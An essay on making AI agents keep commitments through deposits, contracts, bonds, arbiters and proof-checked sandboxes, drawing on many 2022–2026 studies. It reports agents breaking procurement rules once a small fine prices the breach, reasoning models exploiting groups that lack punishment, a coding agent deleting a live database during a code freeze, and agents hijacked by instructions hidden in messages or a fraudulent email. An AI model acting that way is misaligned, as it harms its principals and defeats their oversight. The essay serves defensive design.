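A program that commits an agent runs as written, but a deposit works only if the prospect of losing it changes what the agent chooses. Suppose agent A has sold an exclusive licence to a dataset and posted collateral as a guarantee, and a second buyer then offers a good price. Whether the collateral stops A from selling again depends on what kind of agent A is.

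A might value the money itself, as an agent would if its training rewarded gains and penalised losses. Or A might not care about money but have instructions to protect its principal's. The collateral then works only as well as those instructions, which may conflict with others, such as an instruction to close deals quickly. A might also be mistaken or hijacked. If it wrongly thinks the first licence has expired, or follows instructions that the second buyer has hidden in a message, it isn't weighing the loss, so doubling the collateral wouldn't change its choice.

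### Agents that learn from payments

In reinforcement learning, an agent is a program that tries actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts itself to earn more. If a penalty reduces the reward, the agent learns from it directly. In *Get It in Writing*, Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022) trained such agents to use contracts that move reward from one agent to another. One agent proposes a contract, which takes effect only if all the agents accept it.

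In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a contract could require a defector to pay a cooperator 2.5. Defecting against a cooperator then earns 2.5, less than the 3 from mutual cooperation. Cooperating with a defector also earns 2.5, more than the 1 from mutual defection. Each agent therefore does better by cooperating, whatever the other does. The payment also compensates the victim, unlike a deposit that a neutral party destroys.

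Christoffersen and colleagues prove that if agents know the whole game and have a rich enough choice of contracts, they reach the highest possible total reward in every equilibrium that doesn't depend on empty threats. This result is stronger than the folk theorems, which don't rule out bad outcomes.

However, the proposer can keep the entire gain. Without a contract, each agent gets 1. If the proposer charges the other agent a signing fee of 2, the other agent gets 3 − 2 = 1, no better than if it had refused, and the proposer gets 5. The proof also requires that only one agent can propose contracts. If several can, the total may fall short.

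The experiments covered five games with two, four and eight agents. In one game, agents eat apples that grow only if someone cleans a nearby river. Cleaning brings no reward of its own, so a contract can reward agents for each piece of waste they remove. Standard training worked in simple games but worked poorly in some of the complex ones. Christoffersen and colleagues first trained the agents under random contracts, then let them learn which contracts to propose and accept. With this method, the total reward in nearly all the complex games matched or exceeded that of a single controller running every agent.

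In *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025), agents can commit to actions without any payments. Each agent proposes its own next action, sees what the others have proposed and decides whether to commit. If everyone commits, the environment carries out the proposals. Otherwise, each agent acts freely. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents learned to propose and accept mutual cooperation. An agent that had proposed to cooperate also learned to refuse to commit if the other proposed to defect.

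In a harder game, an agent that gives way loses 1 while the other gains 2, and if both make the same choice, neither gets anything. Committing to a single round can't help both agents, because one would lose. When the agents could commit to several rounds at once, they learned to take turns, which earns each an average of 0.5 per round. The method also worked in a public goods game, where players either contribute to a shared pot or free-ride. Groups of two to ten agents agreed on a joint plan more than 99% of the time when training penalised proposals that left anyone worse off.

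Zhu and colleagues also tried the earlier contract method in the prisoner's dilemma. Their agents ended up defecting on each other, although Christoffersen and colleagues had reported full cooperation. Zhu and colleagues attribute the failure to the lack of both hand-made rules and a well-chosen set of possible contracts. So agents that respond to payments may still fail to find a contract that works.

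An agent can't break its promise and escape the consequences in either study, because the software adjusts the reward automatically in one and carries out the agreed actions itself in the other.

### Language models that are told to earn points

A language model doing business for a principal usually gets its goals from instructions. Tewolde and colleagues told six models to maximise their own points in five games, then compared ways of helping them cooperate. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, with and without step-by-step reasoning. Together they made more than 50,000 decisions.

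Four of the games were social dilemmas: the prisoner's dilemma, a public goods game, a pricing game that rewards undercutting, and an investment game in which one player can keep the other's money. The fifth game, the stag hunt, served as a check because mutual cooperation is already stable in it. The scores below are averages across the four dilemmas, on a scale where 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

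| Mechanism | Score with all models equally common | Score after selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| Reputation, including partners' earlier partners | 0.227 | Not calculated |
| Reputation, own recent history only | 0.321 | Not calculated |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| Mediation | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| Contracts | 0.801 | 0.999 |

Without a mechanism, all the models except GPT-4o defected almost every time, with or without reasoning. GPT-4o, the oldest, cooperated about half the time, but in the public goods game it contributed only about 20% of the time.

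Under mediation, a model could hand its move to a mediator with a published plan, such as cooperating only if everyone else delegates too. Contracts worked as follows:

1. Each model proposes a payment for each possible action. A player who takes that action either receives the payment from the others or pays it to them.
2. The models vote for all the proposals they approve of. The one with the most votes wins, and a random draw settles ties.
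3. Each model decides whether to sign. The contract takes effect only if all of them do.
4. The models play, and the software adds the payments to their scores.

In this version of the prisoner's dilemma, players get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing. If a defector has to pay the other player 2, cooperating earns 2 and defecting earns 1, whatever the other does. The models were good at designing such terms. In 81% of cases in the prisoner's dilemma and 94% in the public goods game, their proposals left no player with a reason to defect. They did worse in the investment game, where most models succeeded only half to two thirds of the time.

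Tewolde and colleagues prove that contracts, mediation, repeated play and the fuller version of reputation can all sustain any outcome that every player prefers to a Nash equilibrium of the original game. For repeated play and reputation, this holds only if the chance of another round is high enough. Mutual defection remains stable too, so the theorem doesn't predict which outcome the models will reach.

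The large differences in the scores therefore reflect how well the models used each mechanism. In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde suggests that contracts may be easier to use because they state the new incentives outright, whereas models have to interpret a history of past games. Tewolde also warns that the experiment compared particular implementations, so the ranking may not hold for other versions. For example, the reputation systems gave models no way to agree on what counts as bad behaviour.

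The last column of the table shows what happened when more successful models became more common over 1,000 simulated steps. Cooperation became almost universal under the three mechanisms for which this calculation was possible, partly because GPT-4o and Qwen, which often failed to delegate to a good mediator, became rarer. The calculation changes only how common each model is, so it can't show whether selection would also produce models that are better at cheating.

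An agent can sign a contract that works and still lose money for its principal, because results can be unequal even when the average is high. Under contracts, Gemini without reasoning scored 1.14, more than it would have scored under full cooperation, because it collected payments from others. Claude scored 0.56, and Tewolde and colleagues describe it as sometimes "overly nice". In the public goods game, Claude averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 it would have received if everyone had free-ridden, although its results varied widely.

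Contracts were also hard for the weaker models to use. In the stag hunt, Qwen averaged 3.53 out of 5 points with a contract and 3.56 without one.

The experiment shows that language models can work out what a contract rewards when their instructions tell them to care about points. It provides no evidence about detection, delay or bribery, because the software tracked every move and transferred the points automatically.

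### Fines that the principal would pay

A real agent may have to weigh a penalty that is uncertain and falls on someone else. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) tested twelve language models in this situation, with each acting as a company's purchasing assistant. State rules required an environmentally certified supplier. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 for printer toner, while an uncertified one charged $2,800 and delivered sooner.

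Breaking the rule therefore saved the company $2,400. The prompt mentioned either no fine or one of three fines, and described the chance of an audit in words. The last column below gives the chance of an audit at which the expected fine would equal the saving.

| Fine | Audit described as | Break-even chance of an audit |
|---|---|---|
| $2,400 | Unlikely | 100% |
| $4,800 | Possible | 50% |
| $7,200 | Likely | 33% |

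When the prompt stated the rule as a requirement and mentioned no fine, Gemini 3 Flash always chose a certified supplier. It did so 34% of the time with the small fine and 100% of the time with the large one. Gemma 4 fell from 100% to 48% with the small fine. Five of the twelve models stayed at 100%, and the smaller drops in the others could be due to chance, since each figure comes from at most 25 trials. More models showed the effect when the prompt merely mentioned that a regulation existed. In that case, Kimi K2.5 fell from 93% to 40%, and Grok 4.1 Fast from 60% to 8%.

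An agent that only minimised expected cost would break the rule when there is no fine as well as when the fine is small. These models seem to treat the rule as binding until the prompt attaches a fine to breaking it. Okamoto and colleagues compare this to Gneezy and Rustichini's study of daycare centres, where parents picked up their children late more often after the centres introduced a fine.

If the same happens with promises between agents, a deposit that is too small could be worse than none, because it puts a price on breaking the promise. This is an extrapolation, since the experiment tested a legal rule and not an agreement.

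Some models also ignored large fines. When the prompt added a board policy of keeping costs down, five models chose a certified supplier at most 4% of the time, whatever the fine. With a likely audit and a $7,200 fine, breaking the rule would probably cost the company more than it saved, which defeats the purpose of the policy. A deposit could fail for the same reason if the agent considers only the price of the immediate deal.

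Some models complied more often when given evidence of enforcement. When the fine was small, telling Grok that another company had been fined raised its compliance from 8% to 92%. Agent B might therefore benefit from showing A's agent a record of deposits that other sellers have lost.

### Sanctions against an agent with other instructions

*Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) studied punishment in a simulated town where agents running on a Grok model could steal, fight and set fire to buildings, using 79 runs across four studies. In the third study, one agent, whose prompt encouraged conflict, committed at least 86% of the crimes and received 54 of the 57 sanctions. Half the time, an agent that had just been sanctioned committed its next crime within about an hour of game time. Offenders also later targeted the agents that had reported them.

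This is weak evidence about sanctions in general, because nearly all the sanctions went to one agent whose prompt pushed it toward the behavior being penalized. But it illustrates the problem with a hijacked agent, which may understand the penalty and still follow the instruction that causes the breach.

The other agents may have responded to the risk of being caught. With a signed record of every action, victims could prove 92% of their reports, compared with 42% when they had only witnesses. Crime was lower with the record in four of five matched pairs of runs. Hyland-Wood and colleagues designed the record system they were testing, though they registered their plans in advance and published every run.

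In the fourth study, the organisation running the town sometimes cheated by rejecting every complaint against its own agents. The victims kept filing complaints, and none proposed expelling the organisation's agents. An agent may therefore keep relying on a bribed enforcer, even after repeated failures.

Human behaviour doesn't reliably predict how models will react. In the public goods game in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), players could pay to punish one another, and the models did not respond to this option as people do.

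### Deposits, and agents that avoid them

*Breaking the Secret* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested deposits as a way to stop robots and other physical agents from colluding. Each agent puts down a deposit when it joins the group. An agent that reports collusion receives a reward, and the colluders it exposes pay a penalty. The reporting agent must put down a second deposit, which it loses if the report is false. In simulations and physical tests, the scheme suppressed collusion, and the group performed about as well as one whose members never colluded.

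The design assumes that agents are rational and that an honest manager runs the system. It also relies on colluders to expose one another, so it doesn't test whether a hired watcher would notice a breach and respond before a deadline. None of the experiments described here combines a deposit with a hired watcher, a dispute window and the possibility of a bribe.

Agents may also prefer not to face penalties. *PAVE* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which language models chose between a group that punished free-riders and one that didn't. GPT-4o joined the group with punishment and cooperated, while models trained for reasoning chose the other group and exploited it. In a market, agent B could refuse to deal with sellers who haven't posted a deposit. But *Tempting the Agent* (2026), an economic model of markets for AI agents, points out that larger deposits may make honest business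 more expensive, so a strict requirement could drive away sellers who would have kept their promises.

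## Which breaches can be penalised and which must be prevented

Even an agent that cares about its deposit has little reason to keep a promise if nobody can prove a breach. In a payment channel, Bob can easily prove one because Alice's signature is on the old state and the secret she gave him shows that she had revoked it. In CoopEval and similar experiments, the software recorded every move, so proving a breach was never a problem. But suppose agent A has promised agent B a careful market report, and B finds the report careless. No signature or hash can show carelessness, so a smart contract can't verify the breach.

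### What counts as proof

An agent's duties differ in the evidence that a breach leaves.

| Type of duty | Examples | Who can establish a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Checkable by machine | Signing only one licence, staying within a budget, delivering a file in an agreed format | A program, using signatures, records or a test chosen in advance |
| A matter of judgement | Writing a careful report, choosing a hotel that suits a family | A person or AI system that both sides have accepted as arbiter |
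| Beyond proof or repair | Keeping a dataset secret | Possibly nobody, or someone who finds out too late to undo the harm |

Careful drafting can turn a matter of judgement into something a program can check. B could require a source for every figure and a working link to each source. A would then lose its deposit for a missing source, but a report that draws foolish conclusions from good sources could still pass.

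### Recourse: agreeing on the damage in advance

AI agents can do damage with tools they have permission to use. In July 2025, an agent from the coding company Replit deleted a live database during a code freeze, when nobody was supposed to change anything. *Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a deposit scheme for such cases, called Recourse.

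Bindschaedler and colleagues sort actions by what can happen after a mistake. Software can reliably undo a reversible action, such as editing a file whose earlier versions remain available, so nobody needs to pay. A compensable action, such as deleting too many rows from a database with a recent backup, can do lasting damage, but only of a limited kind that both sides have agreed how to measure. An excluded action, such as leaking data or making an irreversible transfer, can do harm that nobody can cap or measure beforehand. Recourse doesn't cover excluded actions, which the researchers would block or leave to a person to approve.

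Before the agent starts work, its operator registers a contract that specifies the permitted action, the part of the system the agent may touch, the recovery method, the losses covered, the payout formula and the evidence required. The operator also locks a bond in a smart contract. Recourse allows a new action only if the bond covers the largest possible payouts on that action and all those still open, combined. A Pisa watchtower, by contrast, can pledge the same deposit to many clients.

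In the database example, an agent may delete rows in one named part of a customer's database. Suppose the payout is $1 per row lost plus $5 per minute of outage. It can't exceed $1,000 per failure, and the bond is $10,000.

1. The agent deletes far more rows than it should.
2. The software connecting the agent to the database signs a receipt, which identifies the command and contains hashes of the data before and after. The database provider signs the receipt too.
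3. A recovery program restores the latest backup and signs a second receipt. It records that 400 rows are still missing and that the database was down for 30 minutes.
4. The customer submits both receipts and claims 400 × $1 + 30 × $5 = $550. The customer also posts a bond, which it loses if the claim turns out to be false.
5. A dispute window opens, in which anyone can challenge the claim by posting a bond of their own. If nobody does, the smart contract pays the customer $550 from the operator's bond.

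Because recovery comes first, the bond pays only for what the backup couldn't restore. The customer bears any loss above the cap. If the agent also sent the rows to an outsider, Recourse would not cover the leak, because the formula includes no price for it.

The automatic payment in step 5 requires receipts signed by the provider or evidence that anyone can check against public records. If only the operator's own software has signed the receipts, the claim goes to an arbiter, because the operator controls the signing key.

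Bindschaedler and colleagues ran 60 trials on local copies of a database, a code repository and a cloud service. All the receipts came from software that the operator controlled, so an arbiter would have had to settle any claim. Automatic payment would require database and cloud companies to attest to what happened, which the current software doesn't support.

### The same result as a trusted escrow

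The main test ran the same simulated database actions under several safeguards. One unit of harm is one deleted row.

| Safeguard | Total harm | Recovered | Paid from a bond | Uncompensated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6,796 | 0 | 0 | 6,796 |
| Local recovery | 6,796 | 1,796 | 0 | 5,000 |
| Human approval | 3,967 | 0 | 0 | 3,967 |
| Trusted escrow | 5,464 | 1,796 | 1,198 | 2,470 |
| Recourse | 5,464 | 1,796 | 1,198 | 2,470 |

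Recourse left 2,470 units of harm uncompensated, compared with 5,000 for local recovery. Payouts account for 1,198 units of that difference. Recourse prevented the other 1,332 by not admitting the actions that would have caused them. Prevention therefore reduced uncompensated harm slightly more than payouts did, even in a system built around a bond. Across ten random seeds, the reduction averaged about 50%, give or take 12.6 percentage points.

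A trusted escrow company achieved exactly the same result, because it used the same payout formula. The blockchain changes whom the parties have to trust. A smart contract holds the bond, so no company can keep it. Anyone can challenge a claim, the payment goes through even if the operator refuses to act, and the record survives if the operator goes out of business. These protections might help agents working for strangers, but would add little between two departments of one company.

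It can also be expensive. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate that the fees for an undisputed claim would be less than a cent at test-network prices, but $278, or 28% of the largest possible payout, at the highest price they considered.

The bond must also cover failures that happen together. In another simulation, a bond of ten times the cap covered bursts of eight failures but not bursts of sixteen. A faulty update to a model that many agents share could easily cause a larger burst.

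### How sure a challenger has to be

A customer might claim for 900 missing rows when only 400 are gone. The smart contract will pay unless someone challenges the claim, and a challenger risks money by doing so. Let *b* be the claimant's bond, *g* the ratio of the challenger's bond to it, *c* the cost of inspection and *p* the challenger's confidence that the claim is false. The challenger wins *b* if it is right and loses *g* × *b* if it is wrong, and it pays *c* either way. Its expected gain is

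*p* × *b* − (1 − *p*) × *g* × *b* − *c*,

which is positive when

*p* > (*g* + *c*/*b*)/(1 + *g*).

If the bonds are equal and inspection costs almost nothing, a challenger must be just over 50% sure that the claim is false to expect a profit. If inspection costs a tenth of the claimant's bond, the threshold is 55%. Reducing the challenger's bond to a quarter of the claimant's then lowers the threshold to 28%, but also makes it cheaper to harass honest claimants. If inspection costs as much as the claimant's bond, a challenge can't be profitable even if the claim is certainly false.

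The formula counts the cost of inspecting only one claim, but a challenger must also inspect honest claims to find the false ones, as in the inspection game. So if an inspection costs a tenth of the bond, inspecting is profitable only when more than one claim in ten is false. Bindschaedler and colleagues accept that small or unusual contracts may go unwatched until someone pays for watching them.

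In their simulation, the loss rose from 3,782 units to 18,853 when nobody challenged inflated claims. When colluding challengers captured 50% of disputes, the loss was 4,676, and Recourse wrongly rejected 58% of claims. The researchers chose both the faults and the attacks in these synthetic tests. The fivefold increase is a worst case in which no challengers remain, and nobody has measured how many a real system would attract.

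### Why a payment channel cannot tell whether anyone did the work

Agents already make large numbers of very small purchases. *A402* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that x402, a standard that lets a web service ask for payment before it answers a request, handled more than 100 million payments worth $24 million in the seven months after its launch in May 2025. The average payment was therefore about 24 cents, and no arbiter would take a case over that amount.

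Payment channels are cheap enough for such purchases, but they record only balances. If the buyer signs a new balance before receiving the answer, the service can close the channel, keep the money and never reply. If the service answers first, the buyer can keep the answer and refuse to sign. In both cases, the channel's penalty does not apply because neither party has used a revoked state.

A402 adds the work to the channel by running the service in a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor that some watchtowers also use. A second sealed program, called the vault, acts for the buyer.

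1. The vault sets the payment aside and sends the request.
2. The service's sealed program does the work and encrypts the result with a new secret. It returns the encrypted result with an incomplete signature on the payment, which only that secret can complete.
3. The vault checks the incomplete signature and approves the payment on that condition.
4. To collect the money, the service has to reveal the secret, which also decrypts the result.

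The service therefore can't take the money and keep the result, so no penalty is needed to prevent this. A prototype answered requests in about a third of a second. However, the buyer has to trust the processor's maker, and Li and colleagues don't address attacks that extract secrets from such hardware. The processor also proves only that the agreed program ran, so the service would be paid every time even if that program wrote careless reports.

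In *Accountable Computing On-Chain Contracts for AI Agents Supervision*, Riard (2026) suggests testing the answer instead. An agent would collect a reward only by proving cryptographically that its answer met the buyer's constraints. For example, a buyer might ask for a wine that is within budget and suits a group's allergies, which are kept private. Riard thinks the necessary cryptography is not ready, and isn't sure that writing the constraints would take less work than finding the answer.

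### Checking the work before releasing the money

Many tasks allow a simpler test. Under *PACT* (Sharma, 2026), the buyer and seller sign a contract that states who owes what if the work fails, a facilitator holds the money, and an independent verifier runs an agreed test. PACT is an Internet-Draft, a proposal that anyone can submit to the body that sets internet standards. This version expires on 8 March 2027.

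The contract fixes the test by its hash. Under an earlier version, a buyer could have replaced the test after signing, used the new test to reject honest work, and still kept the work. The test must also require a complete delivery. If it required only that 99% of the returned rows be correct, a seller could return one correct row out of a million and pass.

PACT also includes a rule for the size of the bond. Let *P* be the price, *B* the bond, *E* the amount paid before the verdict and *q* the chance that someone detects a breach, proves it and settles the dispute in time. A seller who delivers rubbish saves the cost of the work, but with probability *q* it loses the bond and the unpaid part of the price. Outsiders don't know what the work costs, so Sharma assumes the worst case, in which it costs as much as the price. Honest work is then the seller's best choice if

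*q* × (*P* − *E* + *B*) ≥ *P*,

which means that

*B* ≥ *P* × (1 − *q*)/*q* + *E*.

With a price of 180, nothing paid in advance and a bond of 18, *q* must be at least 180/198, or about 91%. If *q* is only 50%, the bond must be 180. Each unit paid before the verdict raises the required bond by one unit.

PACT's default is therefore to check every delivery before paying, so *q* is 1 and deterrence needs no bond. Sharma considers this affordable when a check costs a small fraction of 1% of the price. At around 1%, checking a random sample makes sense. Above roughly 10%, no bond a seller would post could make it worthwhile for outsiders to look for breaches. These thresholds come from the formula rather than experience, since Sharma knows of nobody running the protocol.

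### Who receives a slashed bond

ERC-8004 and ERC-8183 are proposed standards for agents on Ethereum and similar blockchains. ERC-8004 provides registers of agents' identities, reputations and checked work. Under ERC-8183, a client locks a payment, a provider submits work, and an evaluator decides who gets the money. According to Moonbeam's *The bond should pay the victim* (2026), both were still drafts as of 7 September 2026 but already in use on several blockchains.

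ERC-8183 did not yet specify what happens to a provider's bond after a failure. The designs under discussion would destroy the bond. Moonbeam wants it to go to the client, up to the amount of the proven damage, and plans to sell guarantees that work this way, though it had not yet launched its contracts.

Pisa destroys a failed watchtower's deposit so that the tower can't pay it to a fake client. This risk is smaller if each job has its own reserved bond, because a seller who stages a failure with a fake buyer only moves its own money around. If one bond backs many jobs, a fake buyer could empty it before real buyers file their claims.

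PACT divides the money in a fixed order:

1. The buyer gets back any part of the price that the seller has not yet received.
2. A separate fund repays the successful challenger's costs.
3. The bond compensates the buyer for money already paid.
4. The challenger receives a reward from what remains of the bond.
5. Anything left goes wherever the contract directs, by default to someone outside the dispute.

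In Sharma's example, if someone exposes a fraud after the seller has received the 180, compensating the buyer uses up the whole bond of 18. This leaves no reward for the challenger, so only the buyer has a reason to challenge. Even when there is a reward, the seller can offer a challenger more to stay silent. PACT would pay the full reward to everyone who independently finds the fraud, which makes bribery more expensive, but Sharma admits that a seller can still bribe the discoverer when there is only one.

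People may rarely ask for a check. Moonbeam cites a report of twelve requests for a resolution across 96,475 registered agents, and concludes that people skip optional checks. Many of those agents may also have been inactive, or their work may have given no cause for complaint.

### AI judges

*ADRP* (Stone, 2026), another Internet-Draft, separates disputes that code can resolve from those that need an arbiter. Code can establish that a signature is invalid, that an agent's authority had expired or that the agent acted outside its instructions. Arbiters decide whether the work was good enough and what an unclear order meant.

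For orders of up to $1,000, the arbiters are a panel of AI systems with four hours to decide. Human arbiters handle larger orders. Stone works for SwarmSync.AI, which would choose the arbiters.

In the draft's example, a small business asks an agent to book a $250 hotel room in Portland. The business means Portland, Oregon, but the agent books a room in Portland, Maine. The agent's signed log proves that it made the booking, but not that it chose the wrong city, because the order named no state. Nobody broke a provable promise, so the panel divides the cost of the misunderstanding, returning $175 to the business and leaving $75 with the hotel's side. The business also loses half of its $25 filing fee, so it recovers $162.50 in all.

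Such cases may be common. Stone reports that about 40% of disputes at Kleros, a decentralised arbitration service, turn on unclear terms.

The draft gives no error rate for AI panels. Like watchers, judges that run on the same model may fail together. If each of five judges is wrong in 10% of cases, the majority is wrong in about 0.9% if they err independently, but in 10% if they all make the same mistakes. Stone recommends mixing model providers, checking for judges that vote alike too often, and having a separate panel re-examine a random sample of rulings. Choosing judges at random makes it harder to bribe a panel in advance, but gives no protection if one operator controls most of the pool.

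AI judges also have to read evidence written by people with money at stake. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) points out that a hotel could word its description to win a good rating from an AI judge without being a good hotel. The paper suggests testing the judge on misleading examples before signing, specifying what evidence it will see, and keeping its first verdict so that nobody can ask again until the answer changes.

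### Requiring a proof before the action

Ciliberto and colleagues mainly aim to prevent breaches. Their design, published in October 2026, runs the agent inside a sealed environment called the Airlock. The agent can reach the outside world only through the tools its contract allows. Before each use of a tool, it must supply a mathematical proof that the terms of the contract will still hold. If a small checking program accepts the proof, the Airlock carries out the action. Otherwise the Airlock blocks the action, and the agent receives an error message.

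The Airlock itself works out what the agent has to prove. For each tool, the contract includes a model of everything that could happen when the agent uses it. The terms must hold in every outcome the tool could lead to, from every starting situation consistent with what the agent can see. The model must also allow at least one outcome. Otherwise, an action it didn't cover would pass automatically, because there would be no outcomes to check.

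Finding a proof can be hard but checking one is easy, so the agent finds the proof. It can use any other program to help, since a wrong proof will fail the check. Prices and messages may change during the search, so each proof covers a limited number of updates and then expires.

In the main example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and a visa. The agent may commit at most €2,000, send the passport only to the consulate, and book only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10. An AI model that both sides chose at signing rates the hotels. The Airlock holds the passport and the agency's €300 fee.

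1. The agent tries to book the Belvedere, which pays the agency a commission. The hotel has no rating yet, so no valid proof exists and the Airlock refuses.
2. The agent requests a rating and gets a 5. It asks again, and the Airlock returns the recorded 5.
3. It requests a rating for the Aurora, gets an 8 and books a room for €900. A further booking for €1,200 would now fail, because the total would be €2,100.
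4. A fraudulent email tells the agent to send the passport to another address. The agent tries to obey, but it can't prove that the address belongs to the consulate.
5. The agent tries to collect the €300 before the visa arrives, and the Airlock refuses. Once the bookings and the visa are complete, the Airlock pays the fee without asking the family.

If the consulate refuses the visa or 30 days pass, the family gets the €300 back.

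The Airlock checks only whether each action keeps the terms. It doesn't detect the commission or recognise the fraud. The family therefore doesn't need to read the agent's code or predict its behaviour, whereas a player in a program equilibrium would. Ciliberto and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the terms hold at every moment for any agent, including a malicious one. They have checked the proofs in Lean.

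### What prevention still takes on trust

None of the assumptions is about the agent, but several are about the systems around it. The checking program must reject false proofs. The Airlock must run the software that both sides inspected, and ensuring this again depends on trusted hardware. The models of the tools must include everything the outside services can do. If the model of a payment company left out a charge the company could add, the records might show €1,950 when the family had spent €2,050.

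The terms must also express what the parties want. Ciliberto and colleagues give the example of a contract that requires a flight and a hotel but doesn't require their dates to match, so the agent could comply at every step and still arrange a useless trip. They suggest using AI systems to look for such gaps before anyone signs.

If the agent's language model runs on another company's servers, that company receives everything the agent sees, including secrets. The travel contract therefore hides the passport's contents from the agent, which can still send the document.

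Ciliberto and colleagues have not yet tested whether people can write such contracts with reasonable effort or whether agents can find the proofs in time. An agent that can't find a proof does no harm, but it doesn't finish the job. They want future tests to count completed tasks and refused actions as well as violations, because a system that refused every action would have no violations.

### Penalty and prevention compared

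| | Penalty | Proof before each action |
|---|---|---|
| Irreversible harm | Pays compensation afterwards, up to the size of the bond | Blocks the action, if the terms and models cover it |
| Vague terms | An arbiter can interpret them after a dispute | The parties must make them precise or appoint a judge before signing |
| Main costs | Idle collateral, watching and disputes | Writing the terms, modelling the tools and finding proofs |
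| Agents that don't care about losses | No deterrence, though the bond can still compensate the victim | Works as it does for any other agent |
| What gets past it | Breaches that nobody notices or can prove | Actions outside the Airlock and harms that the terms omit |

Irreversible harm is the clearest case for prevention, because a bond large enough to deter a breach may be far too small to repay the loss. Suppose agent A could earn $100 by leaking a file, and the leak would cost B $1 million. If B could prove half of all leaks, a bond of just over $200 would deter an agent that wanted to maximise its earnings. But that bond would cover only about one five-thousandth of B's loss if the leak happened anyway, for instance because someone had hijacked the agent. In the travel example, the Airlock stopped the passport from going to the wrong address even though the agent had already fallen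 for the fraud.

Prevention is weaker when the breach is a failure to act. The Airlock can stop an agent from booking a bad hotel, but it can't make the agent find a good one. If the agent does nothing for 30 days, it has kept every term, and the family gets its €300 back but has no trip. In distributed-systems terms, the Airlock provides safety but not liveness. A bond could pay the family for the missed holiday, and a machine can easily check whether a deadline was met.

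A penalty also suits frequent small mistakes that do a known amount of damage. Requiring a proof before every change to a database could take more resources than restoring a few rows from a backup, although nobody has compared the two. A penalty can also cover cases where the assumptions behind prevention fail. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest that reserved funds, deposits or insurance could pay out when an outside service breaks its own limits, as the payment company did when it added a charge.

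A and B could use both prevention and penalties for their exclusive dataset licence. An Airlock could hold A's signing key and refuse to sign a second licence. A bond could compensate B if the dataset arrived late or failed an agreed test, and an arbiter could decide whether the dataset suited B's purpose. None of this would stop A's principal from secretly selling a copy kept outside the Airlock. If B can't rule that out, it should pay no more than the data would be worth if a competitor also had it.
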